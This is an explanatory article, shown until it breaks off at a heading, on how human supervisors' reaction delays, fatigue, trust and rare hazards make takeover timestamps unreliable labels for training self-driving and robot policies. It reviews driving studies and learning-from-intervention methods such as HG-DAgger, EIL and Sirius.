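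The 520 averages had a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures variation between experimental conditions, not between individual responses. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. In one of the experiments it lists, young drivers heard an alarm in an urgent situation with light traffic. Their mean takeover time was 2.58 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for skewed response times, the median driver takes 2.4 seconds, one in 20 takes more than 4.4 seconds, and one in 100 takes more than 5.6 seconds. Liang and colleagues conclude that a fixed time budget cannot suit everyone, and propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer.

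Records from cars on public roads show shorter delays. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in California's disengagement records. The four manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average is near the bottom of that range, so manufacturers with short times must have contributed most of the cases.

These records are seriously limited as evidence about safety labels because California asked manufacturers for the time between the test driver being alerted to a technology failure and taking manual control. If a driver noticed an error without being alerted, that interval had no starting point. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) point out in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, a report for the Mineta Transportation Institute, that the rules also didn't specify whether the interval ended when the driver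 steered, braked or accelerated.

Favaro and colleagues also ran a simulator study, which shows that a driver's first input is a poor guide to effective control. They obtained usable data from 36 people who sat in a self-driving car on a simulated highway for up to 30 minutes. At the start of an S-shaped bend, the automation switched off and a voice repeated "Danger! Take back control" until the driver did so. The most common steering response came at about 1.29 seconds, while braking responses peaked at 5.11 seconds. Sixty-nine percent of participants unintentionally left their lane. The average maximum drift from the centre of the lane was 0.91 metres at 55 mph and 1.99 metres at 65 mph.

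All but one of the participants still thought they had taken over successfully. Most had accelerated before braking, and about a third of that group later remembered braking first. Operators may therefore give unreliable answers when asked after a shift whether they reacted slowly or waited on purpose.

### When there is no alarm

In comparisons within studies, which hold the situation constant, people respond 0.58 seconds faster with a request than without one. A simple comparison of averages from the meta-analysis gives the opposite result, with 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 without. However, only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a request, and these conditions differed in other ways, such as how urgent the situation was.

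Another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies and estimates that alerts reduce takeover time by 64.7%, a much larger effect. At that rate, a response that takes 2.7 seconds with an alert would take 7.6 seconds without one, compared with about 3.3 seconds using Zhang and colleagues' estimate. Differences in the hazards and in what drivers were doing could explain much of this difference, so neither figure is reliable for converting between response times with and without an alert.

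Averages of this kind are also biased because, as Zhang and colleagues note, studies leave out people who never respond. Suppose 85 of 100 drivers take over after an average of 2.7 seconds and the other 15 do nothing. The reported average would be 2.7 seconds, but a safety log would have 15 missed interventions. The bias is probably worse without an alarm, because people can more easily miss the failure altogether.

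Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, provide the most detailed timing data on unprompted takeovers. Participants watched a simulated car drive around a bend in 15-second trials. At some point the steering acquired a constant bias and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. There was no alarm, and drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The researchers varied how quickly the car would leave the road if nobody acted. If this time budget is F seconds, their model gives an average response time of about

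response time = 0.64F − 0.33 seconds.

Drivers therefore respond about 2.7 seconds after a failure that would take the car off the road in 4.7 seconds, which leaves 2 seconds to spare. For each additional second available, drivers took 0.64 seconds longer to respond. McDonald and colleagues found an increase of only 0.27 seconds per second in their analysis of takeover studies, nearly all of which used some form of takeover request. The tasks differed, but a plausible reason for the gap is that an alarm is just as loud when the danger is distant, whereas a slow drift is harder to see than a fast one, so drivers who have more time to respond to a silent failure often have weaker evidence that anything is wrong.

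Individual drivers were also inconsistent. About 61% of the variability in the remaining safety margin came from differences among the same driver's responses, and 35% from differences between drivers. Listening for target letters while supervising reduced the margin by about 0.1 seconds and made responses roughly 10% more variable.

These results are close to a best case because every trial contained a fault, though some were negligible, and participants had been told to keep the car on the road. They were so ready to act that they took over before the fault began in 2.5% of trials. The car left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but simulations based on the fitted model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible real failures.

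Drivers did worse in *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a more varied simulator study. Each of 48 drivers encountered six silent failures, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and a construction zone in the car's path. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible 8 to 15 seconds ahead. On average, drivers took over with 1.1 seconds left (standard deviation 0.98 seconds). They did not take over in 32 of 218 events. The margin was about a second longer for visible hazards than for hidden ones, and 0.6 seconds longer by day than at night.

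The length of this delay depends on whether it is measured from when the hazard appears, when the policy makes its error, or when that error becomes visible. A figure of 7 seconds or more would be misleading, because a parked car is visible long before anyone steps out from behind it, and a driver approaching roadworks has no reason to intervene until the car fails to slow down. The participants also had some advantages over ordinary drivers, since they had all practised on one silent failure and three-quarters of them had a display showing what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both.

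Drivers did even worse in other experiments. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites one in which 75% of participants could not prevent the car from leaving its lane after the automation switched off without warning. In another, described by McDonald and colleagues, the automation switched off after drivers had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. They took roughly 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it fully. A distracted safety driver could be similarly slow, but these times are a poor guide to how quickly an attentive one would respond.

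Alarm studies are therefore most useful for estimating how long people take to judge a problem and act once they have noticed it. For an attentive supervisor, 1 to 3 seconds is a reasonable range. This may be too long for someone already holding the controls, because many alarm studies gave drivers other tasks. The time needed to notice the error must be added. That time may be negligible if the car swerves violently, but a subtle error can go unnoticed until the crash.

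### How evidence of danger builds up

The threshold model in the previous section treats each impression of danger separately. *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation* (Goodridge, Billington and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this kind of model with evidence accumulation, in which the driver adds up evidence over time and acts when the total is large enough. In an accumulation model, a small error that persists can trigger the same response as a large error that has just begun.

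Suppose a car drifts away from the centre of its lane at c metres per second, so that its error after t seconds is ct metres. A driver with a fixed threshold of θ metres acts after θ/c seconds. A driver who adds up the error over time acts when the total, ct²/2, reaches A, which takes √(2A/c) seconds. The table uses θ = 1 metre and A = 0.5 metre-seconds. The last column is for a driver with a threshold of 0.4 metres who then takes 0.6 seconds to move, whatever the drift speed.

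| Drift speed | Fixed threshold | Accumulation | Lower threshold plus movement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.25 m/s | 4.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.2 s |
| 0.04 m/s | 25.0 s | 5.0 s | 10.6 s |

With a fixed threshold and no movement time, the car is always 1 metre off centre when the driver acts. With accumulation, it is 1 metre off at the fastest drift but only 0.2 metres off at the slowest. Mole and colleagues likewise found that drivers responded at smaller errors when the failure was more gradual, and they suggest accumulation as an explanation. But a fixed threshold followed by a movement time also produces smaller errors at slower drifts, and the last two columns barely differ until the drift is very slow. The finding counts against the simplest threshold model but doesn't prove that drivers accumulate evidence.

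The accumulation account makes a specific prediction about ambiguous hazards, such as a pedestrian at the kerb who might or might not step out. Evidence arrives slowly and some of it points the other way. In a standard version of the model, evidence arrives at an average rate v with random noise of size σ, and the driver acts when the total reaches a. The response time then has

mean = a/v and variance = aσ²/v³.

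With a = 1, v = 1 and σ = 0.4, the mean is 1 second and the standard deviation is 0.4 seconds. Halving the rate of evidence doubles the mean to 2 seconds but nearly triples the standard deviation, to 1.1 seconds. Ambiguous hazards should therefore produce later and more variable takeovers, even when one person watches the same scene twice. Some of these takeovers will come too late to prevent a crash.

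Real response times become more variable as they get longer, but McDonald and colleagues report that the spread grows only in proportion to the mean, more slowly than this formula predicts. The model would fit the data better if the rate of accumulation varied from one occasion to the next, perhaps with attention.

Researchers have also built models in which the amount of evidence a driver needs before acting falls over time. Dinparastdjadid (2020) used one in *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation* to predict when drivers would respond to a takeover request and whether they would brake or steer. The falling threshold represents time pressure, since a driver who keeps waiting for better evidence may run out of time. If the threshold also falls when drivers take over without a request, they would eventually act on weak evidence, sometimes when nothing was wrong.

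Supervisors often respond to a difference between what the machine does and what they expected. Mole and colleagues describe braking models in which drivers ignore any looming they expect the automation to handle, which agrees with the road data in the previous section. The delay therefore depends on the error, and people take over sooner after a sudden swerve than after a slightly late turn. Subtracting the same delay from every timestamp would put some labels too early and others too late.

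### Delays in policy steps and metres

At ten decisions a second, even a quick takeover comes many steps after the event that prompted it:

| Delay | Policy steps | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s, average in California's records | 11 | 16 m | 33 m |
| 2.25 s, average for urgent situations in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues | 23 | 31 m | 65 m |
| 2.72 s, average for all situations in that meta-analysis | 27 | 38 m | 79 m |
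| 4.4 s, exceeded by one driver in 20 in the log-normal example | 44 | 61 m | 128 m |
| 10 s, lower end for drivers who had looked away | 100 | 139 m | 291 m |

A driver who takes 2.25 seconds from step 0 reaches the brake about 24 metres from the parked van. Given the stopping distances in the previous section, that is enough room to stop on a dry road but only just enough on a wet one. A driver who takes 4.4 seconds hits the van before touching the brake. These figures assume that the error is obvious at step 0. If it becomes visible half a second later, the driver who takes 2.25 seconds also hits the van on a wet road.

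Robot arms often make decisions at a higher rate than self-driving cars but move more slowly. At 20 decisions a second, a delay of 2.7 seconds covers 54 policy steps, and an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels almost 70 centimetres. Delays measured in driving studies may not carry over to robot arms, because an arm fumbling with a can rarely threatens anyone and its supervisor can wait much longer than a driver heading for a van.

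## How supervision changes with fatigue and trust

In the silent-failure study by Mole and colleagues, drivers watched the road for 15 seconds at a time. Safety drivers and robot operators may watch for hours, mostly seeing a machine work properly. People become worse at noticing rare events as such a watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research back to experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, in which performance reliably fell after half an hour. A telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

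Sleepiness, distraction and trust in the machine can also cause the same missed takeover. A sleepy supervisor struggles to stay alert at any task, a distracted one is looking at or thinking about something else, and a trusting one has seen the machine succeed so often that watching it no longer seems necessary. A short break may restore vigilance, but it won't replace a night's sleep or undo a month of learned trust. The causes also reinforce one another. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes people whose vigilance has declined as more vulnerable to both distraction and drowsiness.

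According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the vigilance decrement happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), a test-track study of conversation as a remedy for fatigue, cites earlier work that found sleepiness and mind wandering after 15 minutes of automated driving. Because of the decrement, supervisors should perform worse at minute 30 of a shift than at minute 5. If they perform worse in hour six than in hour one, sleepiness, distraction or trust is a more likely reason than the decrement.

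### Watching an automated car for 40 minutes

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the vigilance decrement occurs in people supervising a car. Participants sat in a simulated automated vehicle for 40 minutes and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw a car stopped dangerously at an intersection, which the automation could not detect. The 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also tended to react more slowly as the drive went on, and described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

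The same team later ran a version with 60 drivers on a foggy rural road. Dangerous cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and each stopped car was visible for a third of a second. Most of the decline came between the first and second ten minutes. Drivers who passed a stopped car every two seconds detected a smaller share of the dangerous ones than drivers who passed one every four seconds, which suggests that the task was tiring rather than boring.

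The size of these declines may not carry over to ordinary supervision, because few real shifts require someone to inspect 15 to 30 parked cars a minute. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks driving researchers use to study vigilance. Pressing a button is also easier than taking control of a moving car.

### Lower sensitivity, a higher threshold or lapses

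Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why detection falls. People may lose sensitivity, raise their threshold for responding, or have lapses, which are short periods when they stop watching.

The three explanations have different consequences for labels. Suppose one situation in ten is dangerous, and a fresh supervisor has a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1. Each of the other supervisors in this table catches 69% of dangers, but for a different reason:

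| Supervisor | Takes over when dangerous | Takes over when safe | Share of takeovers that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 16% | 37% |
| Sensitivity falls to 1.5 | 69% | 16% | 33% |
| Threshold rises to 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 53% |
| Not watching 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 37% |

A takeover by a supervisor with a higher threshold for intervening is better evidence of danger than a takeover by a fresh supervisor. A takeover is worse evidence if the supervisor has become less able to tell danger from safety, and equally good evidence if the supervisor only has lapses of attention. In all three cases, the absence of a takeover becomes weaker evidence that the policy was safe.

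The timing of takeovers also changes. In the accumulation model from the previous section, a driver took 1 second on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. Raising the amount of evidence the driver requires by half increases the average to 1.5 seconds and the standard deviation to 0.49. Cutting the rate at which evidence arrives by a third, as lower sensitivity might, produces the same average but a standard deviation of 0.73. A higher threshold therefore delays labels fairly consistently, and engineers who knew the average delay could shift the labels earlier by that amount. Lower sensitivity also delays them but adds much more random variation, which no single shift can remove. Lapses would leave most takeovers on time and make a few very late or missing.

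Klein and Feltmate describe conflicting findings. Many early studies found that people raised their threshold but kept their sensitivity. A later analysis of 138 experimental conditions, published between 1980 and 1992, found that sensitivity usually fell too. Thomson and colleagues then argued that much of this apparent loss was an artefact. In many vigilance tasks, people make almost no false alarms, so when they raise their threshold, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall any further. The standard calculation then wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity.

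To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures. One group also saw occasional words for other creatures, which sometimes caused false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these other words, the rise in threshold remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also found that threshold shifts and lapses account for most of the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate conclude that measured losses of sensitivity can be artefacts, but that rejecting them in every situation is unjustified.

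In the 60-driver experiment, drivers raised their threshold during the drive, and their measured sensitivity fell slightly. But in simulations Klein and Feltmate discuss, this sensitivity measure can fall when only the threshold has moved. The share of dangerous cars was also almost twice as high in the practice drive as in the main drive, so drivers may have raised their threshold partly because they learned that hazards were rarer than they expected. For supervised driving, the evidence therefore supports a rising threshold better than a loss of sensitivity, though lapses may explain part of the decline.

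### When failures become rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in sessions too short for much fatigue. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects professionals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, used real dashboard videos to test whether drivers miss more hazards when hazards are rare. Sixteen licensed drivers watched clips lasting a third of a second, said whether each contained a hazard, and then learned whether they were right. They missed 18.2% of the hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7% when only 4% did. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, and sensitivity did not change significantly, so the drivers had raised their threshold for reporting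 a hazard.

In another experiment, 32 people missed 36.6% of hazards when one clip in ten contained a hazard and 56.9% when one in a hundred did. Telling half the participants about this effect and asking them to avoid it made no significant difference. The 56.9% is a rough estimate because each person saw only five hazards in that session.

People miss even severe hazards more often when hazards are rare, though the increase is smaller than for less severe ones. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined these data with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. In the main experiment, the miss rate for the most dangerous quarter of hazards rose by 12 percentage points when hazards were rare, compared with 32 points for the least dangerous quarter. When participants could correct a mistaken key press, the effect for the most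 dangerous quarter was no longer statistically significant, so some of those misses may have been key-press errors.

Raising a threshold as dangers become rare can be a sensible response. The cautious supervisor introduced earlier, with a sensitivity of 2, considers a missed danger about 24 times as bad as a needless intervention. If that person always uses the threshold with the lowest expected cost, an improving policy has these effects:

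| Share of situations that are dangerous | Best threshold | Dangers caught | Share of takeovers that were justified | Missed dangers per 10,000 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 93% | 25% | 67 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 62% | 12% | 38 |
| 0.1% | 2.9 | 20% | 8% | 8 |

The road gets safer at each step because the number of missed dangers falls. But the labels get worse, because the supervisor misses a larger share of the dangers and a larger share of the takeovers are unnecessary. By the last row, the supervisor misses four out of five dangers, and 11 out of 12 takeovers are unnecessary. A team that needs labels for the policy's remaining failures would have to ask supervisors to intervene more readily than is sensible in daily operation.

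Feedback may determine how much more often people miss hazards when hazards are rare. Without feedback after each clip, Kosovicheva and colleagues found no significant difference in miss rates (26.6% when hazards were rare and 23.6% when they were common), though Song and Wolfe's more sensitive analysis of the same experiment found a small effect. Supervisors get uneven feedback. If they ignore a doubtful situation and nothing happens, they learn that waiting was fine, but if they take over, they usually never find out what the policy would have done.

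In some other tasks without feedback, people instead widen their idea of what counts as a target. For example, they start calling purplish dots blue when clearly blue ones become scarce. A robot operator who did this would start correcting minor wobbles once serious failures had disappeared. Song and Wolfe found no sign of this with road hazards, but judging a robot arm's wobble may be more like judging colour, because the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable is vaguer than it is for road hazards.

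### Trust and looking away

The experiments above asked people to keep watching. On real roads, drivers can decide that the car doesn't need them.

The most reassuring field evidence comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a study of Tesla drivers by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. Autopilot controlled the car for 34.8% of the miles driven. The researchers examined 18,928 cases in which Autopilot was switched off and identified more than 8,000 "tricky situations". According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of these and responded in time in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other", and none involved a slow response or a missed detection. Fridman and colleagues conclude that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance".

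This result is weaker than it looks because the sample started from disengagements, so it left out cases where a driver missed a problem and kept Autopilot on without consequence. Training logs miss the same cases. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* also argues that the study falls well short of showing that safety concerns are unfounded. InsideEVs reports that a later MIT study modelled drivers' glances around 290 disengagements that the drivers had started themselves. Electrek describes that study's main result as a noticeable fall in attention with Autopilot on. Both findings can be true if drivers look away when the road seems easy and look back before it gets difficult, but that strategy fails when something unexpected happens on an easy road.

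Drivers also differ greatly. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT's AgeLab in which 14 people with no experience of such systems drove a Tesla for a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. The warnings escalated until the system locked the driver out 16 times, and 12 of these lockouts involved the same driver. A warning doesn't mean that the driver missed a danger, but if a fleet pooled its logs, the times that driver didn't intervene would count the same as anyone else's.

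The best-known failure of a professional supervisor happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator had been running the car for about 19 minutes. According to Bus & Motorcoach News, the board found from interior video that the operator had looked away from the road for an extended period, towards where she had put her phone. The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path.

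Most of the vigilance decrement can occur within nineteen minutes, but the video suggests that the operator was distracted, and trust in the car may have made it easier to look away. A shift five hours shorter would not have helped. Engineers knew from the crash that the policy had failed. If the pedestrian had jumped clear and the operator had never looked up, the log of a car making ten decisions a second would have contained 56 steps of uninterrupted driving towards a person. A method that treats uninterrupted driving as acceptable would have used those steps as examples of acceptable driving.

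### Managing fatigue in test drivers

Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, published its approach to test-driver fatigue in August 2022. In *Waymo's fatigue risk management framework*, Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues propose measures to prevent, monitor and reduce fatigue during road tests. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) lists five parts: continued education, awareness and reporting, real-time vigilance checks, "supplemental engagement" and schedules that adapt to the driver. Driver-facing cameras can help, but Favaro told Axios in *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) that technology alone isn't the solution.

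If supervisors lose attention because they have too little to do, conversation or an additional task may keep them alert. If watching has exhausted them, another task adds to the load, and a break would be better. *Underload on the Road* favours the first explanation, and the 60-driver experiment favours the second. Supervisors may need more activity on a quiet motorway at night but a break in a crowded city centre.

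A programme designed to prevent crashes may still leave labels inconsistent. For example, a driver can take control two seconds later than usual and still stop safely and comfortably, but the label will be two seconds late.

### The first hour and the sixth

Suppose one operator supervises the approach to the parked van throughout a shift. In hour one they take over at step 10, as operator A did, and in hour six at step 25, as operator B did. With a one-second pre-intervention window, steps 0 to 9 count as bad in hour one and acceptable in hour six, although the car did the same thing both times. The operator's name wouldn't reveal the difference, so engineers would also need to record the time since the shift began and since the last break.

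This example is an inference from detection experiments. Greenlee and colleagues counted button presses, and Kosovicheva and colleagues counted responses to video clips. Neither group measured how the quality of takeover labels changes with hours on shift, or trained a policy on labels from tired supervisors.

Robot-learning researchers, too, have discussed fatigue more than they have measured it. In *Easy-IIL*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that fatigue may degrade the data people collect. Their method has a second program collect most of the data while a person watches and steps in when the robot is close to failing. Ten participants rated their workload on simulated tasks, and five of them also did so on real ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, average ratings were between 25 and 38, compared with between 57 and 82 for the best conventional method, while success rates were about the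 same. The study did not track whether people's interventions got worse during a session. Watching may feel easier than operating at first, but it is the kind of work in which vigilance declines over time.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by showing supervisors the same recorded failures at different hours of a shift, mixed with recordings in which the policy recovers. An engineer who looked only at the takeover rate could mistake a less responsive supervisor for a better robot. In the first table above, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.5 cuts the number of takeovers by 43% with no change in the policy.

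## What a policy learns from late interventions

In the van example, a takeover at step 25 harms the training data in two ways. The correction shows how to recover from trouble but not how to avoid it. And if engineers use the takeover as a safety label with a short pre-intervention window, they blame the wrong steps. Methods that only copy corrections have the first problem, while methods that also learn from the timing can have both.

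### Recovery without avoidance

Spencer and colleagues construct a small example in which copying corrections never fixes the underlying mistake. A robot comes to a fork. If it turns right, it never needs help. If it turns left, it reaches a second fork in a state the expert considers unacceptable, so the expert takes over and turns left again, which is the correct way out. HG-DAgger keeps only the expert's part, so its dataset contains only left turns at the second fork. A policy that turns left at both forks copies this data perfectly but needs rescuing on every run. A policy that turns right at the first fork also has zero copying error, so training on this data doesn't favor it.

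Similarly, a policy could drive straight at the van until step 25 and then brake exactly as the supervisor did. With only 1.5 seconds left, it could not stop in time on a wet road. Even on a dry road, a single wrong action might cause a crash.

More rounds of training may not fill the gap. In the next round, the policy still misses the turn at step 0 but brakes by itself at step 25. A supervisor who is comfortable with a margin of 1.5 seconds has no reason to step in, so the early turn never enters the dataset. If the supervisor was only distracted the first time, they may catch the error sooner this time. But that requires another intervention, and the training is usually meant to reduce interventions.

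In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues had a person supervise a real car, one-tenth of full size, as it learned to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 560 steps of driving, 223 of them by the expert. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which also uses the timing of takeovers, needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them by the expert. But the HG-DAgger policy weaved from side to side. Its jerkiness, a measure of how much the steering angle changed, was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to a dataset that consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. The experiment covered only one corner and one expert, and it did not vary how late the expert intervened.

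Zhu, Meger and Dudek varied the delay directly in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. They trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid robot, using three datasets of equal size with different average delays:

| Delay in the training data | Reward | Terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

Increasing the intervention delay from low to high tripled the number of terminations (runs that end early in failure) and cut the reward by a fifth. The late corrections were less useful as training data. Wrong labels cannot explain the worse results, because HG-DAgger does not use the moment of takeover as a label.

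In this experiment, any benefit of late takeovers was too small to make up for the missing examples of avoidance. A benefit was plausible because late takeovers expose a policy to more unusual states, which might make it more robust, as added noise sometimes does. However, the humanoid was too hard for people to control, so a program decided when to intervene and an expert policy supplied the corrections. Delays may do more harm when real people intervene, because a person acting in a hurry may also steer badly.

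### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer and colleagues designed EIL to teach avoidance as well as recovery. It learns a function Q(s, a) that gives a cost to each action a in each state s, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. The algorithm divides every log into three groups:

- Policy steps well before a takeover are good, so their cost should be at most B, a fixed cut-off.
- Policy steps in the pre-intervention window are bad, so their cost should be above B.
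- The expert's action at each step of the correction should cost less than any alternative in the same state.

Each violation adds a penalty:

| Type of step | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Good | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Bad | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Expert's | the sum, over every other action a′, of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

Suppose B is 0 and the function gives driving straight at step 22 a cost of −0.4. If step 22 is bad, the penalty is 0.4, and training raises the cost until it reaches 0. If step 0 is good and driving straight there has a cost of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3, and training lowers the cost. HG-DAgger corresponds to using only the expert's steps.

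Engineers can also mark the expert's first few steps as bad, because the car is still in danger then. The policy still learns to copy the expert's actions, but it also learns to avoid getting into those situations. Spencer and colleagues did not do this in most of their tests, since a skilled expert recovers quickly.

They used a window of 15 steps, or about 3 metres of travel. They chose it because the car's controller planned 15 steps ahead, and they judged the expert's reaction time to be much shorter than that. EIL therefore worked well in a setting where delay hardly mattered. For the van, with a takeover at step 25, the choice of window makes a large difference:

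| Window | Steps marked bad | Steps wrongly approved | Steps wrongly condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 20 to 24 | 0 to 19 | None |
| 15 steps | 10 to 24 | 0 to 9 | None |
| 25 steps | 0 to 24 | None | None |
| 30 steps | −5 to 24 | None | −5 to −1 |

A 5-step window labels the missed turn at step 0 as acceptable. This can be worse than ignoring the timing, because HG-DAgger has no example for step 0, while EIL has one that favours driving straight. A 30-step window labels both the missed turn and the five steps before it as bad, even though the car had no reason to turn during those five steps.

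A 25-step window is right here only because the delay is 25 steps. If the same supervisor takes over at step 10 on the next approach, a 25-step window labels 15 sound steps as bad. So a fixed window requires the supervisor's delay to be consistent, even if it is long. Spencer and colleagues write that badly chosen windows gradually bring EIL's performance down to that of HG-DAgger. The van example suggests that it could fall further, since false approvals train the policy to make the mistake.

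Spencer and colleagues later tested the effect of inconsistent interventions in a simulated racing game. The expert was a program that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it intervened in some and ignored others. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. In the real-car test, by contrast, they had trained the supervisor to intervene consistently.

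Late interventions can also harm other methods that learn from timing. In simulations reported in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), RLIF got worse when interventions came a fixed number of steps late, while the paper's own method, RIFT, still performed well.

### Discarding the suspect steps

A more cautious approach is to treat the steps before a takeover as unreliable instead of bad. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, do this in a system called Sirius. It sorts the data into human demonstrations, interventions, pre-intervention steps and ordinary robot steps. It then gives each step in a category the weight

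weight = desired share of training ÷ actual share of the data.

Intervention steps make up half of the training, demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot steps make up the rest. Pre-intervention steps get a weight of zero. Suppose a log of 1,000 steps contains 100 demonstration steps, 100 intervention steps, 150 pre-intervention steps and 650 ordinary robot steps. Intervention steps are 10% of the log but 50% of the training, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each demonstration step gets a weight of 1, and each ordinary robot step gets 0.4/0.65, or about 0.6.

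Liu and colleagues set the pre-intervention window to 15 robot actions, or about 2 seconds, based on their operator's average reaction time. If the operator takes over at step 25, Sirius drops steps 10 to 24 but keeps steps 0 to 9 as actions to copy, so it still trains the policy to miss the turn. A longer window would fix this, and dropping five sound steps along the way would lose only a little data. In EIL, the same five steps would wrongly count as evidence that sound driving is bad. However, Sirius never teaches the policy that steps 10 to 24 were mistakes.

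Liu and colleagues tested their method on two simulated and two real manipulation tasks, and report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods, including Intervention Weighted Regression. Treating pre-intervention steps as ordinary robot steps lowered success on both simulated tasks, so removing them helps. But each task had only one operator, so assuming a single reaction time is much safer here than it would be for a fleet.

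In an earlier paper, *Learning from Interventions using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (2020), Bi, Dhiman and colleagues tried to restore the missing examples by moving interventions back in time to make up for the supervisor's reaction delay. If the assumed delay is 10 steps, a takeover at step 25 counts as one at step 15. Researchers have since applied this idea to corrections by real drivers.

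Moving the supervisor's action back unchanged would cause a new problem, because the hard swerve that is right at step 25 is too violent at step 15. Spencer and colleagues describe the method as using a hierarchical policy based on sub-goals. A sub-goal such as "be in the left half of the road" makes sense at both steps, even though it requires different steering at each. The assumed delay still has to be about right, because moving the takeover back by only 10 steps leaves the missed turn at step 0 out of the data.

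### Giving a mistake credit for the rescue

In reinforcement learning, a late rescue can make the preceding mistake look like good behaviour. Reinforcement learning methods score an action by the reward it brings and the estimated value of the situation it leads to. If the method rewards rescues, and driving straight towards a van leads to one, then driving straight gets some of the credit.

This problem arises in Q-OIL, which Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their study of interventions. Q-OIL adds a bonus to each action a person takes during a correction, which encourages the robot to explore what the person did. If a single network learned both the bonuses and the value of future states, the bonus at step 25 would spread back to every earlier step. A bonus of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, would raise the estimated value of driving straight at step 0 by 0.5 × 0.99²⁵,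 or about 0.39.

Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by using two networks. One learns only the task reward and estimates the value of future states. The other adds the bonus to the human's own actions, so the bonus cannot spread to earlier actions. In simulation, this version performed about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version without separate networks got worse as the bonus grew.

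Labels based on the final outcome can create the same problem, as with π∗0.6. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) describes how crediting every step of a rescued episode reinforces the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. If the episode fails despite the rescue, the same rule penalises the human's correction. The paper proposes applying the outcome label only to what the policy does after the intervention. For the van, the label would cover only the steps after the supervisor hands back control at step 60, so it would neither reward nor penalise the mistake at step 0. The human's steps would still serve as examples to copy.

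### Asking supervisors how late they were

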